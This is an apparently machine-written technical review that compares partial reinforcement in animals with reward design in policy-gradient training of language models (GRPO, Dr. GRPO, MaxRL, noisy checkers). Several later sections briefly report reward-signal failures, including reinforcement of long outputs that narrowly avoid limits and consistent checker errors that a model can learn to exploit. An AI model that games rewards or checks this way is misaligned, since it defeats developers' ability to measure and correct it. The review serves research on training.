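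The prediction fits some data closely. Gallistel reports that pigeons fed on one trial in ten took ten times as many unrewarded trials to extinguish as pigeons fed on every trial. In rats that had learned to approach a food tray at a signal, extinction began after about three times as many trials if a third of the signals had brought food, and about five times as many if a fifth had. But the prediction doesn't fit the lever presses that Mowrer and Jones counted. Their rats on a ratio of four made 272 presses, when the predicted number was about 512.

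Gallistel has since modelled extinction as change detection. The detector in his model estimates the reward probability from the animal's record, finds the point where a change would best explain that record, and signals a change when the evidence passes a threshold. He simulated training at four reward probabilities, from 0.75 down to 0.1. With a threshold of 100 to 1, the detector took about as many trials as the pigeons did.

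But if animals track rewards per unit of time, extinction could depend on that rate rather than on the share of trials that are rewarded. The two usually go together, because leaving out rewards lowers both. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect depends on learning*, separated them by giving either one or two pellets on every trial. The two-pellet signal had twice the reward rate, but extinction did not reliably differ.

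Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, kept the rate constant instead. Some mice heard sounds that lasted 10 seconds on average and brought a sugar pellet half the time. Others heard sounds that lasted 20 seconds on average and always brought one. Both groups therefore received one pellet for every 20 seconds of sound, and their responding declined at about the same speed once the pellets stopped. The mice had still learned the difference in probability. In the first extinction session, those used to certain reward searched the food tray more than the others in the ten seconds after the sound ended without food. The result is only weak evidence that probability does not affect extinction, since the data were just two to three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. In rats, probability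 does affect extinction even when the reward rates are equal.

### Behavioural momentum

The American psychologist John Nevin argued that frequent reward makes behaviour more persistent, which seems to contradict the partial reinforcement extinction effect. His behavioural momentum theory compares a response to a moving object. The rate of responding corresponds to velocity, and resistance to disruption corresponds to mass, which grows with the rate of reward in that situation:

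$$\log \frac{B_x}{B_0} = -\frac{f}{r^{\,b}}$$

$B_0$ is the response rate before a disruption and $B_x$ is the rate during it. $f$ is the strength of the disruption, $r$ is the reward rate, and $b$ sets how much the reward rate matters. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and a disruption cuts responding to a quarter of its old rate. If the reward rate were four times as high, the same disruption would cut responding only to half its old rate.

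Nevin and three colleagues tested the theory in 1990. Pigeons pecked a disk that was sometimes red and sometimes green. Under both colours, pecking produced food about once a minute, but under red the birds also got free food. They pecked more slowly at red, presumably because much of the food came without pecking. But when the experimenters fed the birds beforehand or stopped all food, pecking declined less at red than at green. The total amount of food given under red, including the free food, had made pecking there more persistent.

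*The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) summarises how Nevin reconciled this with the older finding. A partial schedule lowers the reward rate, which makes behaviour easier to disrupt, but it also makes extinction a smaller change. Nevin's equation for extinction includes both effects:

$$\log \frac{B_t}{B_0} = -\frac{t\,(c + d\,r)}{r^{\,b}}$$

$B_t$ is the response rate after time $t$ in extinction. The constant $c$ is the effect of breaking the link between response and reward, and $d\,r$ is the effect of removing rewards that used to come at rate $r$. If $b$ is 0.5, responding lasts longest when $r = c/d$. Below that rate, richer schedules produce more persistent behaviour, and above it they produce less persistent behaviour. This is why responding can last longer after the richer of two lean schedules, but lasts longer after partial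 reward than after continuous reward. Even at equal reward rates, persistence also depends on other features of training, such as the delay between response and reward, so reward rate can't be the only thing that gives a response its "mass".

### Where the effect reverses or disappears

The effect appears most consistently when separate groups have separate schedules. When each subject has both schedules, it sometimes reverses. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, compare two experiments with opposite results. In Svartdal's experiment, people watched a sequence of two button presses and had to enter its opposite. The screen's colour showed whether correct answers would always or only sometimes bring the feedback "correct". After the feedback stopped, people persisted longer under the colour that had signalled consistent feedback, although separate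 groups showed the usual effect. In Kruse and Overmier's experiment, rats had to press one lever after one signal and a different lever after another. They persisted longer with the response that had been rewarded only half the time. Lowe and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of responses. They propose that an expectation of no reward can keep a response going only if that response differs from the one that was always rewarded.

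The effect is also reversed in toads. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* describes toads that crossed a runway once a day to sit in water, which they absorb through their skin. Toads that reached water every day learned faster than toads that reached it on only some days, and they kept crossing for longer after the rewards stopped. Both groups absorbed similar amounts on days with water, so the amount doesn't explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that each reward strengthens a habit and the toad doesn't anticipate the reward. In a later experiment, some toads found a salt solution on the days without water, which neither hydrated nor dried them. After the rewards stopped, these toads gave up crossing about as quickly as toads that had always had water, so the reversal depends on what happens on an unrewarded trial.

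Cazares, in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, tested for the effect in mice trained to fear a tone. On each of two days, all the mice heard three tones that were each followed by a shock, and half of them also heard three tones without a shock. Over the next three days, all the mice heard 12 tones a day with no shocks, and the two groups stopped freezing at the same pace. Doubling the number of tones and shocks made no difference to extinction, nor did using a weaker shock or following only a tenth of the tones with a shock. Studies of fear in people, however, consistently find the effect. Cazares used the same inbred strain of mice, C57BL/6J, as Sanderson and colleagues, so their two null results may have more to do with that strain than with fear or food.

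Partial reward can also reduce how much people do while the rewards last. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* cites a study in which tree planters were less productive on partial schedules than on full ones, even when the partial schedules paid more on average. Slot machines are the best-known everyday example of partial reward, but the evidence on gamblers' persistence is harder to interpret. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational ones to stop responding once rewards end. Long exposure to intermittent wins may have caused this, or people who are slow to give up may gamble more.

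### The time between rewards

A partial schedule also spreads rewards further apart, which affects how much an animal learns from each one. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone predicted a drop of sugar water. A reward followed every tone, and only the wait between trials differed. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned once it began to lick when it heard the tone.

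| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With waits of 30 seconds to 10 minutes, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training, however many rewards it contained. Removing nine out of ten rewards didn't slow their learning, because they learned ten times as much from each remaining reward. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with a one-minute wait and after 3.6 with a ten-minute wait. The rule failed with a one-hour wait, for which it predicted learning in 1.3 trials.

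Mice with longer waits also got fewer rewards each day, which might have kept them more interested. To test this, Burke and colleagues gave another group only six trials a day with a one-minute wait. Those mice learned as slowly per trial as the original one-minute group. They did no better when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after the last trial, so extra unrewarded time there doesn't explain the difference. The rule also held for punishment, as mice with three times as long between shocks learned to freeze in a third as many trials.

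The rule helps explain why animals can learn well on partial schedules. According to Gallistel, an animal needs about the same number of rewards to acquire a response whether they come on every trial or only on some. A partial schedule therefore takes more trials, but the unrewarded ones don't set the animal back. But when Gottlieb tested the time-based explanation's predictions about removing rewards from a continuous schedule, he concluded that his results generally favoured theories in which associations grow stronger.

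Learning may also last longer when repetitions are spaced out. In *Reward learning and working memory*, people learned the values of stimuli through either closely packed or spaced repetitions. After a delay, they better retained the preferences from spaced training.

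## How does each kind of reward change a language model's weights?

In policy gradient training, a reward affects the model's weights only through the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. If two rewards give the same advantages to the same answers, they train the model in the same way, however different their values look. In GRPO, the developer samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and calculates each answer's advantage from the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

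$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that average. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

### Pass or fail

Suppose the reward is binary and a share $p$ of the group is correct. The average reward is then $p$. Correct answers lie $1-p$ above it and wrong answers lie $p$ below it, so the variance is

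$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Dividing each distance by $\sigma$ gives

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With seven correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the stronger push. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, points out that training therefore mostly reinforces successes while the model usually fails, and mostly penalises failures once it usually succeeds. The two sides balance: two correct answers at +1.73 add up to 3.46, and so do six wrong ones at −0.58, apart from the sign. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that this holds for any mixed group. (Some implementations use a slightly larger standard deviation, which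 makes the advantages in a group of eight about 6% smaller.)

All correct answers in a group get the same advantage. *PAPO* (2026) notes that this reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a rigorous derivation.

### Groups that teach nothing

As in the opening example, a group with no correct answers leaves the weights unchanged, and so does a group in which all eight are correct. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this advantage collapse. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

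| Chance of a correct answer | Chance that a group of eight teaches nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% |

When the model solves a prompt less than about 8% of the time, most groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. Larger groups help, but they require more computation.

He and colleagues found collapse rates of 28–45% when they trained models of five sizes on mathematics. Across 245 training runs, the collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect both the collapse rate and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show how much collapse itself lowered accuracy. Collapse can become more common as a model improves, because more of its groups contain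 only correct answers. In one run in *PAPO*, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy levelled off over the same period.

He and colleagues fix collapsed groups by adding made-up rewards when calculating each group's average and standard deviation. In an all-wrong group, the made-up rewards are above zero, so every real answer falls below the average and becomes less likely. The method raised accuracy by 4–6 percentage points over plain GRPO. However, all the wrong answers still get the same penalty, whereas a graded reward could favour the ones that came closest.

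### Large units and small differences

Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both $r_i - \mu$ and $\sigma$ by ten, so the advantages stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves them unchanged. Rewards of 1 and 0, 10 and 0, or +1 and −1 therefore produce identical updates, so a developer can't make success matter more by raising its reward.

The same cancellation can prevent a small weight from limiting a bonus's effect. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents earned an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Changing the weight on that reward over a tenfold range produced no trend in its effect on the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting. When the main reward is the same for the whole group, all of the variation comes from the bonus, even if it is tiny, and the division enlarges that variation to full size.

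Suppose a reward model scores eight good answers, four at 0.90 and four at 0.92. The average is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. GRPO would give the same advantages if four answers were right and four were wrong. A binary check that passed all eight would not have changed the weights.

The update is useful if the 0.92 answers really are slightly better, and harmful if the gap is an error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as true quality plus noise:

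$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \sigma^2 \approx \operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the answer's true quality and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise $\varepsilon_i$. If the answers are equally good, $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ is zero and the update depends only on the noise. Dividing by $\sigma$ keeps that update from being small. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and describes it in image generation, where reward models often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt.

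*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* also reports a test with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics with exact binary rewards. The harm therefore seems to come from combining a noisy score with the division, since either one alone would leave chance differences small or absent.

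### Changing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which keeps the subtraction but drops the divisions by $\sigma$ and by the length of each answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which divides by the average reward instead of $\sigma$. With binary rewards, MaxRL gives a correct answer $(1-p)/p$ and a wrong one −1, and it skips groups with no correct answer.

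| Group of eight | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 | +7 and −1 |
| 2 correct | +1.73 and −0.58 | +0.75 and −0.25 | +3 and −1 |
| 4 correct | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 7 correct | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.125 and −0.875 | +0.14 and −1 |
| Four score 0.92, four score 0.90 | +1 and −1 | +0.01 and −0.01 | Designed for binary rewards only |

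Under Dr. GRPO, the near-tie has a hundredth of the effect it has under GRPO. However, the scale of the rewards matters again, because multiplying them by ten makes the updates ten times as large relative to any KL penalty. Training then moves the model further from its starting point.

The three methods also differ in how much they emphasise hard and easy prompts. Averaged over many large groups, each one moves the weights in the direction that raises the success rate $p$, multiplied by a weight that depends on $p$:

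| Method | Weight | At $p$ = 1% | At $p$ = 50% | At $p$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |

When 1% of answers are correct and answers are sampled in groups of eight, the weights are only about 2.6 for GRPO and 6.8 for MaxRL, because most groups contain no correct answer.

With these weights, the methods maximise different functions of a prompt's success rate, $p$. Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO maximises a rescaled version proportional to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. On that scale, raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 54%. MaxRL maximises $\log p$, so the same improvement counts as much as raising the other prompt's rate from 50% to 100%.

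*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts as a bias to remove. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that prompts with little variation in reward also tend to be those where training can safely take larger steps. In its experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, the division helped most in the middle of training. Noisy gradients could hide the benefit early on, and the gap stopped growing late in training. These experiments used rewards that a program can check, so they don't conflict with the finding that the division does harm when the reward model is noisy.

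MaxRL has done well against GRPO when successes are rare. On a maze task with a very small model, MaxRL using 16 attempts per maze beat GRPO using 128. On four mathematics benchmarks, it matched or outperformed GRPO with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards. Its method, TailRL, treats every possible score as a pass mark and divides the credit for each pass mark among the answers that exceed it. In the opening example of four programs that scored 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, subtracting the average gives the buggy 0.7 program 43% of the correct program's advantage. TailRL gives it only 18%, because the correct program alone gets the credit for pass marks above 0.7.

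### Why low variance slows learning

Without the division, small differences in reward produce small updates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a limit on how fast such training can go. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards across the answers that a model gives to a prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

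$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training.

The limit applies even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, because a ranking doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using an existing reward model instead of human judges as the "true" reward. They trained five other reward models to imitate the true reward, and made a compressed version of it that kept its rankings but shrank the gaps. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

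| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Pairs of the model's own answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of those models worked better than the true reward. Across all the rewards, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. Accuracy mattered more later, because long training on an imperfect reward model can lower the true reward.

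These runs used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers. Its advantages equal Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor, and neither method divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the compressed differences were not enlarged. GRPO does divide by it, which would probably have undone much of the compression. This would have amplified little noise, because the compressed reward contained no ranking errors.

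The variance of a binary reward depends only on the model's success rate, $p$. It equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. A graded reward can add variance by giving different failures different scores. The same reward model can give high variance with one language model and low variance with another, so the best reward model depends partly on which language model is being trained.

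### How much information a reward carries

A pass or fail answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer it judges. It carries a full bit only if both results are equally likely. In general, the amount is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0.54 bits if the model succeeds seven times in eight and 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred.

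A reward equal to the share of ten unit tests a program passes has 11 possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. In Ramasubramanian and colleagues' terms, it combines ten yes-or-no questions: whether the program passed at least one test, at least two, and so on. The answers overlap, since a program that passes seven tests has also passed at least six, so together they carry much less than ten bits.

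A reward model's score can have many more possible values, but some of the variation has nothing to do with quality. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the information that a score carries about quality is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

A graded score carries half a bit of information about quality if quality and noise have equal variance, however many decimal places the score has. To carry one bit, the variance in quality must be three times the variance in noise. If the reward model is oversensitive to length or layout, the score also carries information about those features, which training can't separate from information about quality. A pass or fail from a check that makes errors also gives the learner less information than one from an error-free check.

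A graded reward can also lose some of its information before it affects the weights. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their rewards keeps only the sign of the difference between those rewards. Scores of 0.2 and 0.9 then have the same effect as scores of 0.90 and 0.92, so the graded reward teaches only which answer scored higher.

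### One crash and three mediocre runs

An extreme reward can distort the advantages of every other answer in its group. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) reports this problem in training a 27-billion-parameter model to buy stock for a simulated produce wholesaler. The model played out the rest of a 90-day quarter four times from a saved morning. A malformed command or an overlong output ended a run early, and the simulator scored that run at about −$65,000.

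Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of training. One used profit in thousands of dollars as the reward, with RLOO. The other gave 1 to a run that finished with a higher profit than an earlier recorded run from the same morning, and 0 to any other run, with MaxRL. Suppose the recorded run made −$15,000 and the four new runs turned out as follows:

| Run | Profit | Dollar reward with RLOO | Dollar reward with GRPO | Binary reward |
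|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$18,000 | +17.7 | +0.68 | 0 |
| Second | −$20,000 | +15.0 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Third | −$22,000 | +12.3 | +0.47 | 0 |
| Crashed | −$65,000 | −45.0 | −1.73 | 0 |

The last three columns show advantages. The first three runs did worse than the recorded one, yet the dollar rewards reinforce all of them because the crash lowers the average. The effect of a mediocre result depends on the results around it, as with contrast effects in animals. GRPO's division would limit the size of this reinforcement but not remove it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that as one reward in a group falls without limit, its normalised advantage levels off and the other advantages all approach the same positive value.

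In the actual training, runs that survived alongside one that crashed got an average advantage of +15.32 under dollar rewards, including some that finished more than $3,000 behind the recorded run. Over the first four updates with dollar rewards, the share of runs that reached the end of the quarter fell from 100% to 69%. With binary rewards and the same starting points, 94% reached the end. After two more updates with dollar rewards, the completion rate had fallen to 50% and the average output had grown from 4,181 to 10,506 tokens, though the runs in these updates also started earlier in the quarter. Bansal and colleagues suggest that training had reinforced long outputs that only just avoided the limit.

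They caution that the two recipes they compared differed in how they calculated advantages as well as in the reward. The size of the crash penalty seems to have caused much of the damage, because if a crash had cost $25,000, three surviving runs at −$20,000 would each have had an advantage of only +1.7. The binary recipe also learned nothing from eight of its 16 groups, because no run beat the recorded profit in seven of them and all four runs did in the other.

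## Do the findings on animals apply to a network trained by policy gradient?

A rat tastes its sugar solution, and its memory of the taste can change what it does a minute later. In ordinary policy gradient training, the reward is never part of the network's input. The algorithm uses the reward to update the weights and then discards it. So an animal finding that depends on perceiving or remembering rewards has no obvious counterpart in this kind of training, even where researchers use the same terms for both.

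| In an animal | In policy gradient training | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| A lever press | A sampled answer | The developer can sample many answers to one prompt |
| A food pellet | The reward | The animal perceives the pellet, but the network has no input for the reward |
| The expected reward | The baseline | A group baseline comes from current answers, not from memory |
| A partial schedule | A check that rewards only some correct answers | The check often makes the same error every time |
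| Extinction | More training with no rewards | After release, most models' weights stay fixed |
| Memory of recent trials | Earlier rewards written in the prompt | Ordinary training prompts contain none |

### Contrast and size

Crespi's rats ran more slowly for 16 pellets if they had previously received 256, an effect called contrast. Suppose a developer cuts the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.1. GRPO cancels the scale of rewards, so the advantages stay the same. Under Dr. GRPO they fall to a tenth, but they would be just as small for a model that had only ever received 0.1. Neither method produces contrast, because both compare an answer with other answers to the same prompt, not with rewards from earlier in training.

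Some developers use a critic instead, which is a second network that learns to predict the reward. A critic does carry expectations over from earlier training. If it predicts 0.9 when the reward for a correct answer drops to 0.1, a correct answer gets an advantage of −0.8 and a wrong one −0.9. Training then makes either answer less likely when it comes up, which looks like negative contrast. But these pushes cancel out on average, because probabilities must add up to 1:

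$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

Lowering every answer's advantage by the same amount therefore leaves the average update unchanged. The network still learns from the gap of 0.1 in favour of correct answers, but its updates are noisier until the critic has learned the new reward.

Reward size also has different effects in animals and networks. A larger reward mostly makes an animal work harder at something it already knows how to do. A trained network with fixed weights and no mention of reward in its prompt can't respond to a larger reward. When reward size does have an effect, as in training with Dr. GRPO, it affects learning rather than effort, so Crespi's results with rats are a poor guide to it.

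### When the rewards stop

A simple error-correcting learner stops responding sooner after partial reward than after constant reward, the opposite of what animals do, because its lower expectation takes fewer unrewarded trials to wear away. Policy gradient training fails to match the animals in a different way. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, a group with no rewards doesn't change the weights. If nothing else in training changes them, the response is as likely after ten thousand unrewarded answers as it was before, whether the model learned it from constant or partial reward. With a critic, the first updates after the rewards stop are nonzero, but they average to zero because of the cancellation above.

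A KL penalty does cause extinction, because it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence (the usual measure of distance from the reference model), the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\bar r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for that answer. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response 10% of the time, only that response earns a reward, and $\beta$ is 0.2.

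| Reward for the response | Its probability after long training | Long after rewards stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every time | 94% | 10% |
| 1 at random, half the time | 58% | 10% |

The partially rewarded response starts closer to 10%, so it falls to any given level sooner. This is again the reverse of the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

Developers who want to remove a behaviour usually reward a different one instead of withholding all rewards. The old response gets a negative advantage, but only in groups that contain the new one. If the old response has a probability of 90%, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one alternative, but at 99%, only 8% do. Consistent reward can therefore make a response harder to displace by making it nearly certain. This resembles Nevin's behavioural momentum more than the partial reinforcement effect.

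### Learners that infer a hidden state

Some reinforcement learning agents reproduce the animal effect. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) describes one that Redish and three colleagues built in 2007. The agent uses the time since the last reward to infer its state. After constant reward, it classifies even a short gap as a new state, in which it has not learned to respond. After partial reward, it has already encountered gaps, so it classifies extinction as the same state and keeps responding.

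Latent-cause models generalise this idea. The learner assumes that hidden causes produce what it observes, and it stores separate associations for each cause. It infers a new cause when it meets a large and persistent surprise. The old association then survives extinction, because the unrewarded trials teach the learner only about the new cause. The simple error-correcting learner instead overwrites the single value it has.

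Gershman and colleagues tested this on fear in rats. They paired a tone with a shock three times, and a day later played the tone 24 times. One group got no more shocks, a second got five at increasing intervals, and a third got five at decreasing intervals. No group got shocks with the last nine tones. The next day, the researchers gave the rats two shocks without a tone, and a day later they played the tone again.

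| Shocks during the 24 tones | Freezing at the end | Freezing at the later test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 54% |
| Five, increasingly rare | 26% | 32% |
| Five, increasingly frequent | 23% | 56% |

The number of shocks can't explain the difference between the last two groups. A gradual change seems to have altered the original memory, while the other procedures left it largely intact. The groups had only 8 to 12 rats each. Some of the difference was also fear of the box, since the groups differed in freezing before the tone. Gershman and colleagues predict that partial reinforcement during the original training should also reduce the return of fear, if it makes animals assign training and extinction to the same cause.

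### Rewards in the prompt

A language model can learn from a history of rewards written into its prompt. This is in-context learning, in which behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed. The policy gradient mathematics above does not describe this kind of learning, so it leaves open whether models have acquired habits like the animals'.

The findings partly apply. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) gave four models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral five tasks with imaginary slot machines. The models learned which machine paid better within fixed pairs or triplets, then chose between new combinations, as people did in the 2021 experiments with symbols. In one task, a perfect chooser would, in 62.5% of the test choices, have picked the machine that had looked better in its old pair. The models picked it in 72% of the choices, and in 93% when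 the prompt also stated how the two payoffs compared in each round.

Across all five tasks, those comparisons raised accuracy on the original choices from 75% to 82% and lowered it on the new combinations from 77% to 73%. With a neutral list of payoffs, the bias was clear in only two of the five tasks. Hayes and colleagues ran these experiments in March and April 2024, so newer models may behave differently. The researchers also found signs of relative values inside a model with no fine-tuning, so the bias may come from text written by people rather than from reward training.

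There is less evidence on reward schedules. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets for 100 rounds, 200 times per condition. Either both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, or one did so 75% of the time and the other 25%. At the least random sampling setting, the models switched planets after getting no reward only 3–9% of the time when the reward rates were equal, and 1–10% when they were unequal.

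Such persistence resembles an animal's after partial reward, but it hardly varies with the frequency of reward. An animal used to frequent reward should react more strongly to a miss, whereas each model's switching rate hardly depended on how often the planets gave a reward. Wang and colleagues fitted a prediction-error model and attribute the rigidity to a low learning rate and nearly deterministic choice. However, the fitted measure of determinism was at the highest value they allowed, so the true explanation may lie outside the prediction-error model. They also limited each reply to a single token, which left no room for reasoning.

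Other experiments directly test whether a model infers a hidden change. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) taught people and models whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words, then reversed all four correct answers without warning. A learner that infers the switch from one failure can get the other three words right before seeing their new outcomes, unlike one that relearns each word separately.

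In the sessions that Zeng and Wang counted as showing inference, models were correct about 80% of the time on the trial after the first error, and people more than 90%. These figures are high partly because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by accuracy on that same trial. The share of sessions that qualified is better evidence. It was lower for models than for people and rose with model size among open-weight models.

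The reversal was also easy to detect, since correct answers were always rewarded. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate human choices, on a noisier version in which the options rewarded 80% and 20% of the time swapped places after 50 trials. Centaur changed its choices only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all.

None of these experiments directly tested the partial reinforcement effect, which would require giving a model constant reward in one prompt and partial reward in another, then stopping the reward in both. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, sets a useful standard for such a test. The model's behaviour should change after the shift without any change in its weights, and the experimenters should compare different ways of keeping the history and show when old information misleads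 the model.

### Faulty checks as partial schedules

Developers rarely withhold rewards from correct answers on purpose, but their checkers do it for them. For correct answers to hard-to-verify problems, the strictest checker that Tao and colleagues tested amounts to a schedule of roughly one reward in ten. Animals can learn well on such schedules. Whether a network can depends on how well the reward still separates right from wrong:

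$$J = \text{share of correct answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

| Checker | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rules | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Best rules | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model with a low cut-off | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |

If the checker's errors are random, a correct answer earns $J$ more than a wrong one on average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that the group baseline removes the reward that wrong answers get by chance, so the learning signal is proportional to $J$. GRPO partly restores the signal when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, if half of the answers are correct, and the checker rewards half of those and no wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5. In large groups,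 the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is then 58% of what it would be with an error-free checker.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that training is slow when $J$ is positive, makes no progress at zero, and makes the model worse when $J$ is negative. A KL penalty can prevent an extreme collapse, but it can't supply the missing signal. The kind of error matters too. In code training at $J = 0.3$, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward.

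Networks can tolerate a lot of random error. In another experiment in the survey, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. Reversing individual rewards can do more harm than reversing whole groups. In code training, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing them for 10% of single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

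Real errors are seldom random, though. A checker that rejects "1/2" when the reference is "0.5" will do so every time. The network then has two consistent reward schedules, always for the decimal and never for the fraction, so it can learn to write decimals. Such errors also tend to occur together in eight answers to the same prompt, and the network learns nothing from a group in which the checker rejects every answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes the same point about code, where a real test suite's errors persist and are specific to particular tasks.

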